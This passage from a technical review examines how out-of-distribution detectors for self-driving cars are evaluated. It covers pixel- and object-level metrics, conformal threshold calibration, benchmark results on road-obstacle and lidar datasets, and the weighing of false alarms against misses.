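| OOD frames missed when 95% of ordinary frames are accepted | 36% | 22% |

**AUROC** gives equal weight to equal ranges of FPR. The range below 0.1%, which is probably the only part a car could use, takes up a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so it contributes at most 0.001 to AUROC even if the detector catches everything there.

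**FPR95**, in the third row of the table, is about 95% for a useless detector. Shoeb and colleagues call it a more safety-relevant metric. It describes performance at one definite threshold, though that threshold may be one nobody would use. The first detector has the better FPR95, but at an FPR of 0.1% the second catches more than three times as many OOD frames. FPR95 also depends heavily on the OOD inputs that are hardest to catch.

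**AUPRC** is the area under the precision-recall curve, where recall is the TPR and precision is the share of alarms that are real. Shoeb and colleagues prefer AUPRC to AUROC for road images, where OOD pixels are so rare that even a low FPR can produce more false alarms than hits. But precision depends on how many OOD inputs the testers included. With a TPR of 64% and an FPR of 5%, as in one row of the first table, precision is 93% if half of the test inputs are OOD, 11% if 1% are, and 0.013% if one in 100,000 is. An AUPRC from a test set with many obstacles is therefore a poor guide to how often an alarm on the road will be real.

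A detector can also have a good AUPRC and still fail completely on some obstacles. On one road benchmark, a detector called LR had the second-highest AUPRC of the 16 that Shoeb and colleagues list, 83.7%, but its FPR95 was 100%, meaning that it would have had to flag every ordinary pixel to catch 95% of obstacle pixels.

All three metrics usually count pixels, so large objects dominate. If a mattress covers 50,000 pixels and a brick covers 200, a detector can miss the whole brick and still catch 99.6% of the obstacle pixels. **Object-level scores** treat each connected group of obstacle pixels as one object. In simplified form, the overlap score that Shoeb and colleagues use is

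sIoU = area shared by the object and the flagged regions touching it / total area the two cover

The denominator leaves out any part of a flagged region that lies on another real object, so a single region covering two neighbouring obstacles doesn't lose marks for it. An object counts as found if its sIoU is above a limit τ. A flagged region counts as a false alarm if the share of it that lies on real obstacles is τ or less. The results combine into

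F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + false regions + missed objects)

which researchers then average over several values of τ. This treats the brick and the mattress equally, but it penalises an untidy outline even when the alarm would have been good enough to make the car brake. It also gives a missed object the same weight as a false region, and it ignores how far away the object was when the detector found it.

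None of these scores measures how long a detector takes to raise an alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench*, which uses agents that learn by trial and error, also measures this delay. On simple disturbances, the same few detectors mostly did best on AUROC, FPR95 and delay. On harder ones, such as changes in how the simulated world responds to actions, the rankings differed between measures, and some detectors with a good AUROC were slow to cross the alarm threshold.

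### Two meanings of FPR95

Many image-classification papers treat in-distribution inputs as the positives. Their "95% true-positive rate" means the detector accepts 95% of ordinary images, and their "false positives" are OOD images that it wrongly accepts. Their FPR95 is therefore a miss rate, the last row of the table above. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* counts rejected inputs as positives, so it calls the equivalent measure the false-negative rate at a 95% true-negative rate.

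Both versions give 36% for the first detector, but only because its two bell curves have the same spread. For the second detector, one version gives 55% and the other gives 22%, so the convention determines which detector looks better. The image-classification version also fixes the FPR at 5%, which means 1,800 flagged frames an hour at ten frames a second.

### Ordinary driving can limit false alarms

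Developers have plenty of ordinary driving data, and they can use it to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The method is called conformal calibration, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a version for detecting outliers. It makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The engineer chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate α, runs the detector on n ordinary inputs that it did not train on, and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

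k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The detector raises an alarm on any new input that scores above the threshold, and the probability of an alarm on an ordinary input is at most α.

The bound holds because an ordinary input's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when ranked with the n calibration scores. It triggers an alarm only if it lands in one of the top n + 1 − k places, and the chance of that is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is never more than α. With 9,999 calibration scores and α = 0.1%, k is 9,990, so the new score must land in the top 10 of 10,000 places. A limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration scores. With only 500, k would be 501, and there is no 501st score to use as the threshold.

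The guarantee holds for any detector, however bad. A detector that scored inputs at random would also raise false alarms on 0.1% of ordinary inputs, but it would catch only 0.1% of the OOD ones.

The guaranteed false-alarm rate is also only an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that a developer has just one set, which may be an unlucky one. With 999 scores and a target of 0.1%, there is about a 14% chance that the true false-alarm rate is more than double the target. With 9,999 scores, that chance falls to about one in 200. Bates and colleagues give a stricter version of the method that lets the developer choose how small the risk of an unlucky set should be, though it sometimes catches fewer outliers. They also derive an upper limit on the false-alarm rate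 that holds for every threshold at once, so engineers can move the threshold later without losing the guarantee.

Bates and colleagues also show how to limit the share of alarms that are false, which is closer to what a car's passengers would notice. Each input gets a p-value, the fraction of scores at least as unusual as its own:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

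A standard procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg, then determines which inputs in a batch to flag. Suppose a developer applies it to an hour of driving, 36,000 frames, and wants no more than 10% of alarms to be false on average. If only one frame stands out, its p-value must be no higher than 0.1/36,000 to be flagged. With n calibration frames, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so the developer needs about 360,000 of them. The procedure also needs the whole batch before it can flag anything, so it is better suited to searching recordings after a drive than to braking during one.

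### The condition that driving breaks

The ranking argument requires the calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but consecutive video frames don't. Ten thousand frames at ten per second cover only 17 minutes of driving, perhaps all in the same weather.

Taking one frame from each of 9,999 different trips comes closer to meeting the condition, if future trips resemble the recorded ones. The guarantee then applies to a random frame from a random new trip. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% could mean a few brief alarms on most long drives, or one trip in a thousand with an alarm that lasts the whole trip.

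*CODiT* (2022) applies conformal calibration to windows of consecutive frames instead of single frames, so it also takes the order of events into account. However, windows from the same trip still resemble one another. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a common way of combining p-values from many inputs, produces too many false alarms when all the p-values depend on one calibration set. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, the false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

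Some guarantees also cover data that are not exchangeable. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites a proof that conformal thresholds still work for many such processes, but with a weaker limit. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) describes a related result in which the limit loosens in proportion to the distance between the calibration and test distributions. In practice, nobody knows that distance before the drive.

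Even a mild mismatch between the data used to set a threshold and the data it is applied to can raise the false-alarm rate well above its target. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set thresholds on training data for 96 combinations of model and data, covering images, text and documents but not driving. The target false-alarm rate was 10%, but the average on new examples of familiar data was 19.4%. Setting the thresholds on held-out test data instead brought the average to 10.0%.

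An obvious remedy is to recalibrate on recent driving. But nobody has labelled that driving, so it may contain OOD inputs. Balachandran proves that this limits what any method can do. In one imagined world, ordinary inputs have drifted, and more of them now get high scores. In another, nothing has drifted, but some OOD inputs have appeared that look exactly like the most unusual ordinary ones. The unlabelled recordings are identical in both worlds, so any rule has to treat them in the same way. A rule that keeps false alarms at or below α in the first world can catch at most this share of the OOD inputs in the second:

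α / (π + α(1 − π))

The ceiling is 69% when α is 10% and 5% of inputs are OOD. For a car with α at 0.1% and one OOD frame in 100,000, the ceiling is 99%, so the proof is hardly a constraint in normal traffic. If 1% of frames were OOD, perhaps after a storm scattered debris on the roads, the ceiling would be 9%.

### Misses have no matching limit

A conformal limit on misses would need a sample of OOD inputs exchangeable with the ones the car will meet. Developers can get a comparable sample for familiar objects. Taylor and colleagues took a fixed object detector and set a confidence threshold for each kind of weather, at which the detector should miss on average no more than 20% of the labelled objects in an image. On DAWN, a collection of real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, it missed about 19% in every condition and made between 1.6 and 6.2 false detections per image.

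The limit held only when the calibration data matched the driving conditions. On another dataset, BDD100K, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Thresholds set on night images brought misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false boxes per image. A developer who had never recorded at night would not have known that they needed a new threshold.

Developers can collect mattresses, ladders and sofas and calibrate a threshold on those, but they cannot sample next year's unknown objects. A limit on misses therefore has to come from an assumption about what the unknown inputs look like. The impossibility results of Fang and colleagues lead to the same conclusion from theory.

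### How many hits support a claimed hit rate?

Testing on unfamiliar objects is still worthwhile, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the true TPR is 95%. The chance that a detector catches 59 independent OOD objects out of 59 is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

which is just under 5%. A lower TPR would make a perfect result less likely still. So 59 hits out of 59 support a TPR of at least 95% with 95% confidence, and 58 out of 58 fall just short. A single miss makes the test much longer.

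| TPR to support, with 95% confidence | Objects needed with no misses | Objects needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The 59 objects must be independent draws from the population the claim covers. Fifty-nine frames of one mattress are closer to one draw than to 59, and 59 different mattresses support a claim only about mattresses.

This makes road benchmarks smaller than they look. Shoeb and colleagues describe one with 388 obstacles, but these are repeated appearances of 31 distinct objects. Another has 1,709 obstacles in seven categories. For claims about new kinds of object, the number of kinds is closer to the real sample size. Detecting all 31 would support a TPR of at least 91%, and detecting all seven would support at least 65%. Both figures assume that the kinds were a random sample of everything that might turn up on a road,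 but the researchers picked objects that they had thought of and could place safely.

### Tuning a threshold on stand-ins

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) tested whether examples of some threats help to set a threshold for others. The study used the same image collections, network designs and kinds of OOD data as Guérin and colleagues, and also graded monitors on how well they rejected the network's errors and accepted its correct answers. It used four monitors, including softmax confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance, which gave 24 combinations of images, network and monitor. The researchers tested each combination against nine threats, which were sets of unknown classes, damaged images or adversarial attacks.

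For each case, the researchers built four tuning sets. One held only ordinary images, some of which the network misclassified. The second added examples of the threat that the monitor would later face, the third added examples of the other eight threats, and the fourth added all nine. They chose thresholds in two ways, which made 1,728 results. One way maximised F1, with extra copies of whichever group was rarer. The other maximised the g-mean:

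g-mean = √(TPR × (1 − FPR))

They added the extra copies because, in 116 of 864 early runs, plain F1 had produced a threshold so strict that the monitor rejected every test image.

Knowing the threat in advance gave the best thresholds, but a monitor is supposed to protect against threats that nobody has foreseen. Thresholds tuned with the g-mean on ordinary images alone gave a better balance of TPR and FPR than the best thresholds tuned with the eight other threats, and did about as well on F1. Adding the right threat to a tuning set that already contained the other eight made no significant difference, apparently because the other examples outnumbered its own. In the case the researchers examined closely, the mixed threats spread the scores so widely that one tuning method set the threshold too low and the other too high.

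The result is a reason not to include every available kind of strange image in the tuning set, though it doesn't transfer directly to a car. The images had nothing to do with roads, and the g-mean treats a percentage point of TPR and a point of FPR as roughly interchangeable, which is wrong when almost every frame is ordinary. The researchers suggest that a narrower set of threats, chosen through a safety analysis, might work better. For a car, that could mean a set limited to objects that fall off vehicles.

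Many detectors have other settings besides the alarm threshold, such as the level at which ReAct caps large values. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of OOD images used to tune these settings can change a detector's FPR95 enough to alter the ranking of detectors. Instead of using OOD images, they remove some classes from the training data at random, train a new copy of the network on the rest, and treat the removed classes as unknown. They repeat this with different classes and choose the settings that work best on average.

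They compared this with tuning on random noise and on adversarially altered images. On the CIFAR collections, their method gave the best AUROC in 10 of 12 tests for each of two detectors, one with three settings and one with seven. For detectors with a single setting, all three approaches did about equally well. For driving, engineers might remove "bicycle" or "traffic sign" from the training classes and check whether the detector flags them. This would take a lot of computation, as Mondal and colleagues say of networks that label every pixel, because each repetition means training the network again. Bicycles are a regular part of street scenes, so a detector tuned to find them may or may not find a mattress. Because the method maximises AUROC, engineers would still have to choose the alarm threshold.

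A detector could instead collect its own OOD examples on the road by storing whatever it finds most unusual. When Balachandran tested such detectors with only 1% of inputs OOD and arriving in bursts, the stores quickly filled with ordinary inputs, because in the long stretches between bursts even the most unusual input was ordinary. Each ordinary input stored by mistake made similar ones look more suspicious, so the detector stored more of them. Detection got worse in all 96 settings, by up to 0.41 in AUROC. Checking each candidate against a fixed set of familiar data kept the stores mostly free of ordinary inputs, but even a clean store did not improve detection.

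### Detectors in a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) calculated how much a detector can contribute to such an argument. Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. They require 99.99% confidence that the chance of it missing a sign without giving a warning is below 0.002. With 100,000 test images of stop signs, the component may miss no more than 148.

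Suppose that 0.05% of inputs come from outside the conditions the component was built for, such as roads in France or signs with a new design. Nobody can test a representative sample of these inputs, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component fails on all of them. Those failures account for a quarter of the total allowed, so the permitted failure rate inside Germany drops to 0.15%.

A monitor can partly make up for this by catching the component's errors on German roads, because the test images contain examples of those errors. If it catches 85 out of about 200, the measured rate is 42.5%, but at 99.99% confidence the evidence supports a rate of only 30%. Catching 30% of the errors raises the permitted failure rate to 0.0021.

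Developers can claim no such credit for OOD detectors. They can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on data from inside the intended conditions and compare detectors on chosen datasets. But they have no representative sample from outside those conditions, so Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to justify an absolute hit rate. They still recommend using the detectors as "the last line of defense", but leaving them out of the calculation. They make an exception for simple checks with a measurable effect. If half of the out-of-scope cases are cars that have left Germany, and satellite positioning detects 99% of those, a developer can claim credit for catching 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases. This raises the permitted failure rate to about 0.0025.

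The argument seems right for unknown objects, and later work has not overturned it. In 2025, Hodge and colleagues still found that measured performance depends heavily on which OOD samples testers choose. They also criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety.

*Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial solution. A manufacturer could first sell the sensors as part of a driver-assistance feature, which owners would use in many conditions, and record a year of fleet data. If the later automated version is not meant to drive in snow, the recordings would provide real snow, in realistic amounts, for testing whether the detector rejects it. This would give the manufacturer the outside sample that Kläs and colleagues lacked, at least for conditions that occurred during that year.

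Cheng and colleagues also suggest that it may be enough to show that the model's error rate is low on the inputs the detector accepts. Testers then don't have to decide which inputs were OOD, but they need a lot of data. If they check n independent, randomly chosen frames and find none that the detector accepted and the model got wrong, they can be 95% confident that such frames make up less than about 3/n of driving. Showing that they are rarer than one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 frames, each from a separate stretch of driving and each with an answer that someone has checked.

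## How well do detectors work on driving data?

Most published results on detecting road obstacles come from two image datasets. Detectors must score every pixel in both, and most entrants build theirs on networks trained on the Cityscapes street images.

### The two main obstacle tests

Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) set up *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a public leaderboard with two tracks. For the Obstacle Track, they photographed objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads in Germany and Switzerland from various distances, and added 105 pictures from an earlier project. The resulting 327 test images show 388 obstacles of 31 kinds, on several road surfaces and sometimes at night or in snow. Anyone can download the images, but the labels are private, so entrants submit predictions for a server to score.

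Any object surrounded by drivable road counts as an obstacle, whether or not the model has a class for it. Chan and colleagues chose this rule partly because known and unknown classes can be hard to separate, as with cars and vans. But they used only objects that fit none of the Cityscapes classes, so the obstacles also meet the unknown-class definition. Odd-looking tarmac counts as ordinary road, and the scoring ignores everything beyond the road. Another 85 images, taken at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, form a separate track. Chan and colleagues left these out of their own experiments because they differ too much from the training data. That is an odd reason to exclude images from an OOD test, but it makes sense if the aim is to study unknown objects alone.

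LostAndFound, an older dataset from 2016, shows objects on German streets in clear weather, filmed with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. Many of its images are neighbouring video frames, so the same object appears repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues count 37 types of obstacle in the full collection, while Chan and colleagues count nine broader ones. The original labels treat children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes has classes for both. Chan and colleagues removed the images containing them and some faulty labels. The filtered test set, LostAndFound-NoKnown, has 1,043 images and 1,709 obstacles in seven categories.

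### Good results on one test don't carry over

Shoeb and colleagues collected results for both tests in their 2025 survey. The table shows some of them, in percent. Object F1 is the score that counts each obstacle equally, whatever its size.

| Detector | Obstacle Track: AUPRC | FPR95 | Object F1 | LostAndFound-NoKnown: AUPRC | FPR95 | Object F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.1 | 0.08 | 57.4 | 79.3 | 22.57 | 59.3 |
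| UEM | 94.4 | 0.10 | 43.3 | 81.0 | 1.45 | 46.5 |
| LR | 92.0 | 0.20 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 100 | 72.6 |
| PixOOD | 88.9 | 0.30 | 50.8 | 85.1 | 4.46 | 44.4 |
| DenseHybrid | 87.1 | 0.24 | 50.7 | 78.7 | 2.12 | 52.3 |
| Softmax confidence | 15.7 | 16.60 | 6.3 | 30.1 | 33.20 | 10.3 |
| Ensemble | 1.1 | 77.20 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 82.03 | 2.7 |

RbA has the lowest FPR95 in the survey on the Obstacle Track, but the share of ordinary road it flags is about 280 times as large on LostAndFound-NoKnown. This is surprising because the LostAndFound streets look much more like the training images. One possible reason is that the same few objects appear in many frames, so a single object that a detector handles badly can make up much of the hardest 5% of obstacle pixels, which largely determine FPR95.

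LR's FPR95 of 100% probably has a different cause. LR relies on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general network that outlines objects in response to prompts, and Shoeb and colleagues note that SAM doesn't outline an object without a prompt for it. If more than 5% of the obstacle pixels got the lowest possible score because they were never outlined, any threshold that caught 95% of obstacle pixels would also flag the whole road. Yet LR has the highest object F1 on the same test, so an engineer who chose by FPR95 alone would reject the detector that was best at finding whole objects.

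Pixel scores don't predict object scores well on the Obstacle Track either. UEM's pixel scores are almost as good as RbA's and slightly better than LR's, but its object F1 is only 43.3%. An F1 of 78.4% means roughly 55 mistakes, either missed objects or false regions, for every 100 objects found. At 57.4% there are about 150 mistakes per 100, and at 43.3% about 260. Some of these mistakes are only ragged outlines around objects that the detector picked up, which might be acceptable in a car.

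Shoeb and colleagues also tested how much of the progress comes from better scoring methods. They applied maximised entropy, a 2021 method that trains on stand-in objects, to a newer network built on DINOv2. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, the combination had an FPR95 of 1.15% and an AUPRC of 85.4%, both better than any of the 16 published detectors in the survey. On the Obstacle Track, it did worse than the original version, with an object F1 of 38.9% against 48.5%, though the original had an extra step for removing false alarms. Much of the improvement since 2021 may therefore be due to better general-purpose image networks, though it doesn't show up equally on both tests.

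### Results from 2026

The best detector in the original 2021 paper had an FPR95 of 0.8% on the Obstacle Track. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.04%, with an AUPRC of 95.5%, and *LARAD* (2026) reports 0.07%, with an AUPRC of 90.6%. These pixel scores have little room left to improve, and in 2025 Shoeb and colleagues already considered the existing benchmarks saturated.

Object scores have more room for improvement. *SAFe* also reports results on OoDIS, a version of these tests that requires a detector to separate individual objects. On road obstacles, its average precision was 41.7%, or 66.7% when an overlap of half was enough for a match. The previous best scores were 27.2% and 46.5%. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an object F1 of 70.1% on the Obstacle Track images, only 0.3 points above the detector it builds on. *Combining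 Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) reports an object F1 of 43.2% and an AUPRC of 51.3%. UEM has almost the same object F1, but its AUPRC is nearly twice as high.

The results for *SAFe* vary a lot with the choice of test images. In every row, the detector was trained on Cityscapes.

| Test | What it contains | AUPRC | FPR95 |
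|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | Objects pasted into Cityscapes images | 99.6% | 0.004% |
| Obstacle Track | Real objects, road only | 95.5% | 0.04% |
| ISSU, static road obstacles | Road obstacles in a newer, larger collection | 93.8% | 1.7% |
| Anomaly Track | Web images, objects anywhere in the scene | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | LostAndFound with the roadside included | 81.3% | 11.0% |
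| ISSU, static road anomalies | A broader set of anomalies | 32.1% | 16.9% |
| PANIC | Anomalies with labels for each object and category | 94.9% | 23.4% |

The pasted objects in Fishyscapes Static are the easiest for this detector. Shoeb and colleagues left that test out of their survey because many developers also train their detectors on images with pasted objects, so a good score may mean that a detector has learned to recognise pasting. PANIC is among the hardest tests. The lowest FPR95 of the three detectors that Delić and colleagues compared on it was 23.4%.

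Older detectors varied even more. RbA and two related detectors, UNO and EAM, all have an FPR95 of 0.5% or less on the Obstacle Track, according to Delić and colleagues. On ISSU's road obstacles, the versions trained on Cityscapes had an FPR95 between 69% and 98%. Training on ISSU's own images brought this below 2% on the static part of the test, but on the "temporal" part it was still 34% for RbA and more than 90% for the other two. PixOOD and *SAFe*, which use unaltered features from large pretrained networks, stayed at 11% or below on both parts, whichever images they trained on. This is encouraging for detectors of this type, though it comes from one additional dataset.

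*SAFe* is also far too slow for a car. It takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 235 metres. Three quarters of that time is spent on a final step, which uses a newer version of SAM to tidy the outlines and suppress false alarms. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, this step raised AUPRC from 60.4% to 81.3% but also raised FPR95 from 2.5% to 11.0%. Delić and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile. Whether it is worthwhile for a car depends on where the threshold would be set, which can't be determined from either figure.

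### What the scoring leaves out

Both main tests score detectors only on a predefined area of road, which a real car would need another network to find. This restriction can make the task much easier. PixOOD's FPR95 is 0.3% on the Obstacle Track and 54.3% on the Anomaly Track, where objects can appear anywhere. The two tracks also use different images, so the restriction may not explain the whole gap. A car also needs to detect some things beside the road, such as an animal about to run onto it.

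Before calculating object scores on the Obstacle Track, the standard procedure deletes any predicted region smaller than 50 pixels, about seven by seven. Chan and colleagues based this limit on the smallest labelled obstacle. Shoeb and colleagues object that it hides some detectors' ability to find small debris and does not penalise detectors that scatter tiny false alarms across the road. A developer could use the same filter in a car, but a distant brick might then stay below the limit until the car was close.

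**Thresholds are chosen using the test labels.** The benchmark's default method turns pixel scores into regions using the threshold that gives the best pixel F1 on the test labels, which a car on the road won't have. *AD4AD* (2026), a newer driving benchmark, also calculates F1 at the threshold that works best on its test set. According to Shoeb and colleagues, some detectors work well only within a narrow range of thresholds. Choosing the threshold from the test labels hides this problem because it always finds that range. Even with a threshold chosen this way, the best detector in the 2021 paper failed to match 136 of the 388 obstacles at the loosest overlap limit and produced 151 false regions in 327 images.

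**Few unknown objects in test data move.** Researchers can't safely put obstacles in front of traffic, so most test scenes are simpler than real streets. When Nekrasov and colleagues recorded their lidar dataset, STU, two spotters watched either end of a quiet, low-speed road while a third person placed the objects and a fourth drove at no more than 50 km/h. If another vehicle approached, they stopped recording and removed the object. These precautions also kept other traffic out of the scene. Shoeb and colleagues say that research still has to deal with unknown objects that move or are partly hidden. They point out that avoiding an animal calls for a different response from avoiding lost cargo.

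### Detectors that judge the whole image

Another kind of test checks whether a detector can recognize that an entire frame is unfamiliar, for instance because of fog. In a comparison presented in April 2026, researchers ran nine detectors on simulated and real driving images. Each detector was based on reconstruction, density, distance, or a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images. The researchers created the OOD images by applying three artificial weather changes and four adversarial attacks. They measured running time, F1 at five thresholds, AUROC, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

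Distance-based detectors did best overall and were the most consistent across datasets and types of change, with density-based ones close behind. Reconstruction and GAN detectors were less reliable, especially under attacks and complex changes. Early results on road obstacles were almost the reverse. In the 2021 paper, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUPRC of 20.9% and an object F1 of 5.5% on the Obstacle Track, while a method that reconstructs the image had 37.2% and 9.5%.

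The two results are compatible. Chan and colleagues say distance scores did poorly because road surfaces vary, and many look unlike Cityscapes and so receive high scores even where there is no obstacle. A high score for an unusual-looking road is a false alarm in the obstacle test but correct in a weather test. A developer who wants to detect both fog and obstacles such as mattresses may therefore need two detectors, or at least two thresholds. Since software generated the weather in the April 2026 comparison, some detectors may also have responded partly to traces of the image processing, which photographs of real fog would not contain.

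Few tests measure whether alarms are useful as well as whether they match the OOD labels. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* comes closest. It fitted density models to the features of large pretrained networks and tested them on unfamiliar images that included lost cargo, fog, night and Indian roads. These monitors identified OOD images better than existing methods. They also flagged images on which a perception model was more likely to make mistakes, so filtering out those images improved the model's results.

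That link is to perception errors, not to collisions or needless stops. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how this kind of detection affects planning, and Delić and colleagues list connecting their detector to a car's control loop as future work. The simulated driving results described earlier involved planner or hazard monitors, so they are no evidence that a better Obstacle Track score leads to better driving.

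### Lidar and 3D

A mattress on the road is in one respect easier to notice in lidar than in a photograph, because it stands above the road whatever its colour. But lidar returns only scattered points, and a typical object in the STU dataset averages fewer than 50 points and is less than a metre tall. STU has 70 recordings containing anomalies, 68 of them staged.

Simple detectors do poorly on the STU driving dataset. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that, on STU's validation recordings, an ensemble had an AUPRC of 6.9% and an FPR95 of 37.3%, despite an AUROC of 90.9%. Monte Carlo dropout, which imitates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of one network, had an AUPRC of 0.17%.

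In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) raised the AUPRC on STU's test recordings to 61.3%, more than ten times the previous best. They say detection is difficult partly because most lidar points come from road and buildings and very few from classes such as bicycles, so a fixed score works badly for rare classes. Their detector learns to adjust the score according to the network's usual pattern of outputs. They create stand-in objects by raising patches of road into smooth random bumps, so they don't need a separate collection of 3D objects. In one example, an ordinary model labelled an armchair on the road as road surface, while their detector gave the armchair a high OOD score. It also gave high scores to rubbish bins at the roadside, which a driver would probably not want an alarm for.

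STU's scoring leaves out many alarms on ordinary street objects. Nekrasov and colleagues found that detectors were highly sensitive to objects such as parking meters, utility boxes and lamps, which appear in the training data but have no class of their own. They marked these objects as unlabelled and excluded them from the scoring. This makes STU a fairer test of how well detectors find unknown objects, but it omits alarms that would matter to a car in use, because such objects are common on real streets.

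The evaluation also covers only objects within 50 metres that return more than five lidar points. A car braking gently, at 4 metres per second squared, can stop within 50 metres from about 72 km/h if it starts braking at once. At 110 km/h, the car would have to detect the mattress from more than 50 metres away to stop that gently, and even a perfect score on this test would not show that it could.

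Some 3D tests use ordinary traffic recordings instead of staged ones. *OpenAD* annotates uncommon objects in 2,000 scenes from five existing driving datasets, with help from a large multimodal model. However, Nekrasov and colleagues warn that the kinds of odd objects found in existing datasets may also appear in the training data.

### From pixels to alarms per hour

In published tests on still photographs of clear stretches of road, the best current detectors give most of the pixels on a placed obstacle a higher score than almost all of the surrounding road. These tests don't give a detection rate for real roads, and Chan and colleagues warn against reading their benchmark as a safety guarantee.

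Obstacles make up 0.12% of the pixels in the Obstacle Track, or about 810,000 pixels. A detector that catches 95% of these pixels can still miss about 40,000, enough to hide 200 objects of 200 pixels each, or more than half of the track's 388 objects. The best detectors presumably miss far fewer objects, but FPR95 doesn't rule out misses on that scale.

False alarms are just as hard to work out. Road without obstacles covers about 39% of each image, or 810,000 pixels, so an FPR of 0.04% means an average of 324 falsely flagged pixels per image. The 50-pixel filter removes them all if they are scattered specks, but if they form one clump in every image, every frame triggers a false alarm.

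Counting flagged images instead of pixels would avoid this problem, but 327 images are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if they were a random sample of ordinary driving and a detector flagged none of them, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it flags fewer than about 0.9% of ordinary frames. At ten frames a second, that could mean up to about 330 falsely flagged frames an hour.

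## When is a false alarm worse than a miss?

Whether 330 falsely flagged frames an hour would be acceptable depends on how the car responds to them. Passengers may not notice if it briefly eases off the accelerator, but a single false alarm could kill someone if it makes the car brake hard in the middle lane of a motorway. The harm from a miss varies just as widely.

### How each error does harm

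Either a false alarm or a miss can make the car fail to act when it should, or do something dangerous. The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | The car fails to act | The car acts dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | It labels a mattress as road surface and holds 110 km/h | It mistakes a life-size photograph on the back of a van for a real cyclist and brakes hard |
| False alarm | Reflections on a wet street trigger an alarm, and the car sits at a green light with an ambulance behind it | The shadow of a bridge triggers an alarm, and the car brakes hard in front of a lorry |

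Both errors in the right-hand column make the car brake needlessly, so you can't tell from a log of needless stops whether the detector was too sensitive or not sensitive enough.

Errors of the same type can also differ in how much harm they do. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts missing a pedestrian who is crossing the road with mistaking a tree for a street lamp, which might not change the car's behaviour. The harm from a miss also depends on how many frames in a row are missed. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a car approaching a stationary vehicle. A single missed frame has almost no effect, because the car's software keeps tracking the vehicle through eight missed frames. It loses the vehicle at the ninth, and after fourteen misses in a row, the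 car crashes.

Even a correct alarm can do harm. Suppose thick smoke drifts across a motorway and the detector rightly flags it. If the fallback is to stop in the lane, the car will sit where the driver behind can't see it, and driving slowly through the smoke might have been safer. Sinha and colleagues similarly warn that the designers of their delivery drone have to make sure its fallback doesn't land it on a busy road. They point out that a robot always has to choose some action, even when its monitor flags a model as unreliable.

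### A rule for setting the threshold

Decision theory gives a way to weigh the two errors. Let C_miss be the expected extra harm if the car carries on with an OOD input instead of using its fallback, and let C_false be the expected extra harm if it uses the fallback on an ordinary input instead of carrying on. Both are measured relative to the correct choice, so a crash that would have happened either way adds to neither.

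Suppose a frame gets the score s, and π is again the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this frame is OOD is proportional to π × p(s | OOD), and the probability that it is in-distribution is proportional to (1 − π) × p(s | ID). Raising an alarm does less expected harm than staying silent when

π × p(s | OOD) × C_miss > (1 − π) × p(s | ID) × C_false

If C_miss is positive, this rearranges to

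p(s | OOD) / p(s | ID) > ((1 − π) / π) × (C_false / C_miss)

The left side is a likelihood ratio, this time for the detector's score, and the right side is the threshold it must exceed.

If one frame in 100,000 is OOD and a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the bar is 99,999 / 10,000, or about 10. A frame that just clears it has only about a one in 10,000 chance of being OOD, but the alarm is worth raising because a miss would be so much worse. If the fallback is hard braking on a motorway and a false alarm is ten times as bad, the bar rises to about 100. If C_miss is zero or negative, as it might be in the smoke, the car should never use that fallback.

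The same bar marks a point on the ROC curve. The expected cost per frame is

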